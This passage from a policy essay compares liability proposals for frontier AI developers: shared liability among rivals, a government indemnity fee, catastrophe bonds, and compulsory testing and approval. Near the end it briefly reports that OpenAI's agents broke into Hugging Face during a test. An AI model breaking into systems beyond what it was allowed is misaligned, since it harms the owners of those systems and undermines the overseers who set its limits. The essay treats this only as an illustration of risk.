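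Insurers might also lobby against wider liability, which would increase their payouts. Trout answers that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and he cites a study by Yiling Deng and George Zanjani that found surprisingly little sign that insurers had influenced American liability reforms. He takes more seriously the worry that governments would leave safety to insurers and never build their own expertise. He hopes insurers would instead develop standards that governments could later make compulsory.

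### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes keeping the developer that caused a disaster liable and making the other frontier developers pay any damages it could not. American states already do something similar for insurance. When an insurer fails, the others in the state contribute to a fund that pays its customers. Each AI developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power, model size and revenue.

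Suppose there are five developers like the invented one. If one causes the $100 billion disaster, it loses its $20 billion and each of the other four pays $20 billion, so victims are paid in full. The safety measure still saves the developer that adopts it only $200 million a year, but it now also saves each rival $200 million a year. If each rival contributed $50 million a year, the measure would pay for itself and each rival would be $150 million a year better off. Friedman expects developers to make agreements of this kind, share safety tools and audit each other. He notes that many of the largest American law firms jointly own mutual insurers even though they compete. He would add an exemption from competition law to remove doubt about whether such cooperation is legal.

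It is unclear whether rivals would monitor each other. Each of the four would prefer the other three to pay for the measure. They would also need access to a competitor's laboratory to check whether it had adopted the measure, and the competitor would have commercial reasons to refuse. Reactor owners already shared liability through a pool but set up their inspection institute only after Three Mile Island. A handful of AI developers could bargain more easily than the owners of 95 reactors, so monitoring is plausible, but shared liability alone may not produce it.

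The usual objection is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, so that developer would still lose as much as before. But he worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or pass its models to less careful owners. He therefore also considers making rivals contribute earlier. If they paid everything above $10 billion, the developer in the example would lose half as much in a disaster, and the measure would be worth only $100 million a year to it. Requiring it to repay its rivals over time, as he suggests, would restore some of the lost incentive.

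Friedman also expects developers to take care in order to reduce their share of other companies' bills. But the formula he outlines would not encourage much care, because it is based on computing power, model size or revenue, and the safety measure changes none of these. A developer could lower its share by being smaller, but safeguards would lower it only if the formula also counted them.

He argues that if joint liability does encourage recklessness, rivals will have more reason to watch each other, because they, not the public, would bear the cost. That holds as long as the rivals can pay. In the example, each developer faces roughly a 10% chance of ruin each year, and four-fifths of that risk comes from other companies' accidents. A second disaster soon after the first would leave victims with almost nothing.

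### A government indemnity with a fee

Trout's 2024 proposal would have the government take on AI developers' liability in return for a fee on each training run. Anyone who trained a model with more than a set amount of effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in software, would have to join. Because developers would pay before any harm occurred, the fee could reflect even the risk of human extinction.

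Setting the fee requires an estimate of the risk. A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each one was. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn the most for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts choose a particular risk level but the group predicted only 20% would, those who chose it earn a bonus. In theory, an expert who expects the others to be honest earns the most by being honest too.

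Developers would still gain from understating the danger, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, requiring most respondents to be independent, fining collusion and rewarding whistleblowers. The remaining answers would include those of the developer's rivals, who might exaggerate its risks to raise its costs. The method also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so an honest but mistaken panel would set the wrong fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

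Weil objects to taxing AI risk in general. A government can tax carbon dioxide because a ton emitted anywhere does roughly the same damage, but it's much harder to tell how much a particular decision at an AI company adds to the danger. Trout's survey is meant to solve this problem, but his recommended fee solves only part of it because it depends on effective computing power. The invented developer might pay $2 billion a year, the full expected harm. It would then drop its $1 billion product, which is the right decision. But the safety measure would be worth nothing to it, because the measure would not reduce its fee and the government would protect its assets. Trout criticises the government's old nuclear fee for a similar fault. The government could fix this by using the survey to estimate how much particular safeguards reduce the risk, and lowering the fee for developers that adopt them.

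He would return the fees to the industry as money for safety research. Developers underfund this research because their rivals benefit from it too, so the government would add the most money to projects with many contributors. Under quadratic financing, the usual formula for such matching, a project that receives $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that receives $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. Developers that all want a lower fee could therefore reduce the danger together, even if none would pay for the research alone.

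### Bonds that investors lose after a disaster

Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds to protect themselves against hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI developers. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them yearly interest. If a defined disaster happened, the money would go towards the damage. Otherwise the investors would get it back.

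The bond's contract would have to define exactly what counts as a disaster. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. The bond could instead pay when something measurable happened, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, but that event might be a poor sign of real harm. Paying when the whole industry's losses passed a threshold would weaken each developer's reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests setting money aside when a specified technical failure occurs and paying it out once a court confirms who is liable.

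Developers that scored well on an independent safety index would pay less interest, to reward care. With an expected loss of 2% a year and a large premium for uncertainty, developers would pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value annually. If the invented developer had a $500 million bond at 12%, and the safety measure halved both the risk and the annual payment, it would save $30 million a year. The measure would become worthwhile with a bond of about $3.3 billion.

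The market would probably be too small for that. AI Frontiers estimates that five companies each paying about $10 million a year could together support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. It suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even then the invented developer alone would need roughly all of it. Investors also like hurricane bonds because hurricanes rarely coincide with a stock market crash, whereas an AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall. AI Frontiers replies that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares. It adds that if nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. Buyers might also stay away because they could not understand the risk.

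### Testing before release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models what a regulator should do when nobody knows how harmful a new AI system will be. In the model, liability for all harm would lead a developer to make the right decisions if it could pay without limit. Limited liability caps the damages it pays at its revenue in that period, and the developer then releases some systems that it should test first.

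Suppose a system would earn $1 billion and has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of doing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so nobody should release it untested. But the developer would pay at most its $1 billion of revenue in damages, so it expects to keep $900 million if it releases the system. Suppose the law instead requires the developer to test the system on a small group first. If the test shows that the system is harmful, the developer has nothing to gain from releasing it, because damages would take all the revenue. If the test shows that it is harmless, the developer releases it and society benefits.

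Limited liability does the most damage while the risk is uncertain, because the developer keeps the gains if things go well and escapes most of the losses if they don't. Once a test has shown whether a system is harmful, even a capped payment is enough to stop a harmful release. In the 2023 model, compulsory testing and liability together come close to the best outcome if the test is short compared with the system's useful life. Regulatory approval alone is not enough, because developers without liability still build systems that are too novel and risky.

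Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have since changed their recommendation. The 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that a regulator cannot observe what they believe. Even unlimited damages would not deter a developer who expects no accidents. A tax set in advance could correct for optimism only if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was, and developers would gain by pretending to be pessimistic. The best policy in this model is for the regulator to decide whether a system needs a limited trial, then approve or withdraw it based on the results. Guerreiro and colleagues found that this policy still works under limited liability, but they checked only the case in which developers and society agree about the risks.

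This is a strong argument against relying on liability alone, and it fits founders who are sure of their own judgment. But the model assumes that the regulator shares society's estimate of the risk and that this estimate is the right one to act on. A regulator might be too cautious, or might give in to pressure from the companies it supervises, a danger Guerreiro and colleagues mention. They also assume that a trial with few users does little harm, but some systems could cause an accident during the trial itself. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. In the model, if a release cannot be undone, the regulator should simply forbid any system whose expected harm exceeds its benefits.

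### Rules where damages cannot reach

Lawyers have long disagreed about how far regulators should go beyond testing. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gave lawsuits a supporting role until governments write proper rules. Weil replied that regulators know less about frontier models than the companies that train them do. In his view, rules are good at spreading established practices but poor at making companies look for new ones. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe, so following every established practice might not be enough. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to keep looking for safer practices.

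A rule, like a court order, binds even a developer that has almost nothing to lose. But the regulator could order the wrong precautions. Suppose it ordered the invented developer to adopt the $400 million measure, and the measure turned out to cut the yearly chance of disaster only from 2% to 1.8%. The measure would cost twice as much as the $200 million of harm it prevented each year. Ordering precautions also would not stop the developer from launching a product that does more harm than good, unless the regulator could refuse permission to launch.

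Weil acknowledges that lawsuits cannot address some harms. Nobody could sue because an AI system spread political falsehoods. If one company published a model that helped its rivals catch up, and another then rushed out a dangerous system, no court would hold the first company responsible. Companies may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers, however much they would owe afterwards, so he accepts that some security rules and government help may be necessary. Liability would also do little to deter a government that took over AI development, since governments respond more to politics than to damages.

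Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls liability "actively perverse" in certain respects. He is especially concerned that society relies heavily on developers to discover and understand the risks. Liability can discourage them from investigating, as with the Illinois bill's recklessness test. Near-miss damages could make this worse, because a developer's internal estimate of catastrophic risk might help a jury set a multibillion-dollar award. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate models and reduce their risks before any harm occurs. Their findings would also help juries, insurers and bond investors, who need estimates that they cannot easily produce themselves.

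### How the proposals compare

The table compares the proposals in the forms that their authors recommend.

| Proposal | Care | Activity level | Small developers | Victims of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | Improves if warnings are common and victims win | Corrected only by very large awards | Little effect on those that cannot pay | No extra money |
| Narrow catastrophe insurance | Depends mainly on the insurer's conditions | Small effect at $2 billion | Exempt unless at the frontier | About $2 billion more |
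| Joint liability | Depends on monitoring by rivals | Discourages joining the frontier | Heavy burden on any that join | Up to the industry's combined assets |
| Government indemnity | Little effect if the fee depends on computing power | Large effect | Exempt below the computing threshold | Government pays |
| Catastrophe bonds | Small effect at first | Small effect at first | Uncertain | Up to about $500 million at first |
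| Testing and approval | Improves if the regulator judges well | Regulator can block a release | Testing costs weigh more on them | No extra money |

Proposals that rely on lawsuits lose much of their effect if victims rarely win. If the invented developer's victims won one case in four, courts would have to award $28 billion for the smaller accident instead of $4 billion to make the safety measure worthwhile, and the developer owns less than $28 billion. Joint liability and liability insurance would weaken because nobody would have to pay unless a court found the original developer liable. An indemnity fee, a compulsory test and a bond that pays after a measurable event do not depend on a court.

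Joint liability would discourage companies from becoming frontier developers more than it would restrain existing ones. If there were five developers like the hypothetical one, each would expect to pay about $2 billion a year for its own and its rivals' disasters, so a company whose only product earned $1 billion a year would leave the industry. A company that stayed because it had other profitable products would still launch that product, since doing so would add only $400 million a year to its expected payments.

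That matters most for small companies near the frontier. A start-up with $100 million that reached the frontier would have to accept a share of liability for Google's accidents, while Google and the other large developers would together have to pay nearly the whole cost of a large accident at the start-up. The large developers would therefore have a reason to keep the start-up out, and the start-up would have a reason not to join. Trout suggests that the insurance requirement could grow with a developer's activity, which would be easier on small companies. Punitive damages would hardly affect the start-up, because it could lose no more than its $100 million.

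Victims of the $100 billion disaster would now recover at most 20 cents on the dollar from the hypothetical developer. A $2 billion insurance policy would raise that to 22 cents, and joint liability among five such developers could pay them in full. Near-miss damages could leave disaster victims worse off. If the developer had already paid $17 billion for the smaller accident, it would have only $3 billion left for a disaster, while the people hurt in the smaller accident would have received 17 times their losses. A legislature could avoid this by requiring most of the punitive award to go into a fund for victims of later disasters. The developer would still pay the same amount, so it would have the same incentive to prevent the smaller accident.
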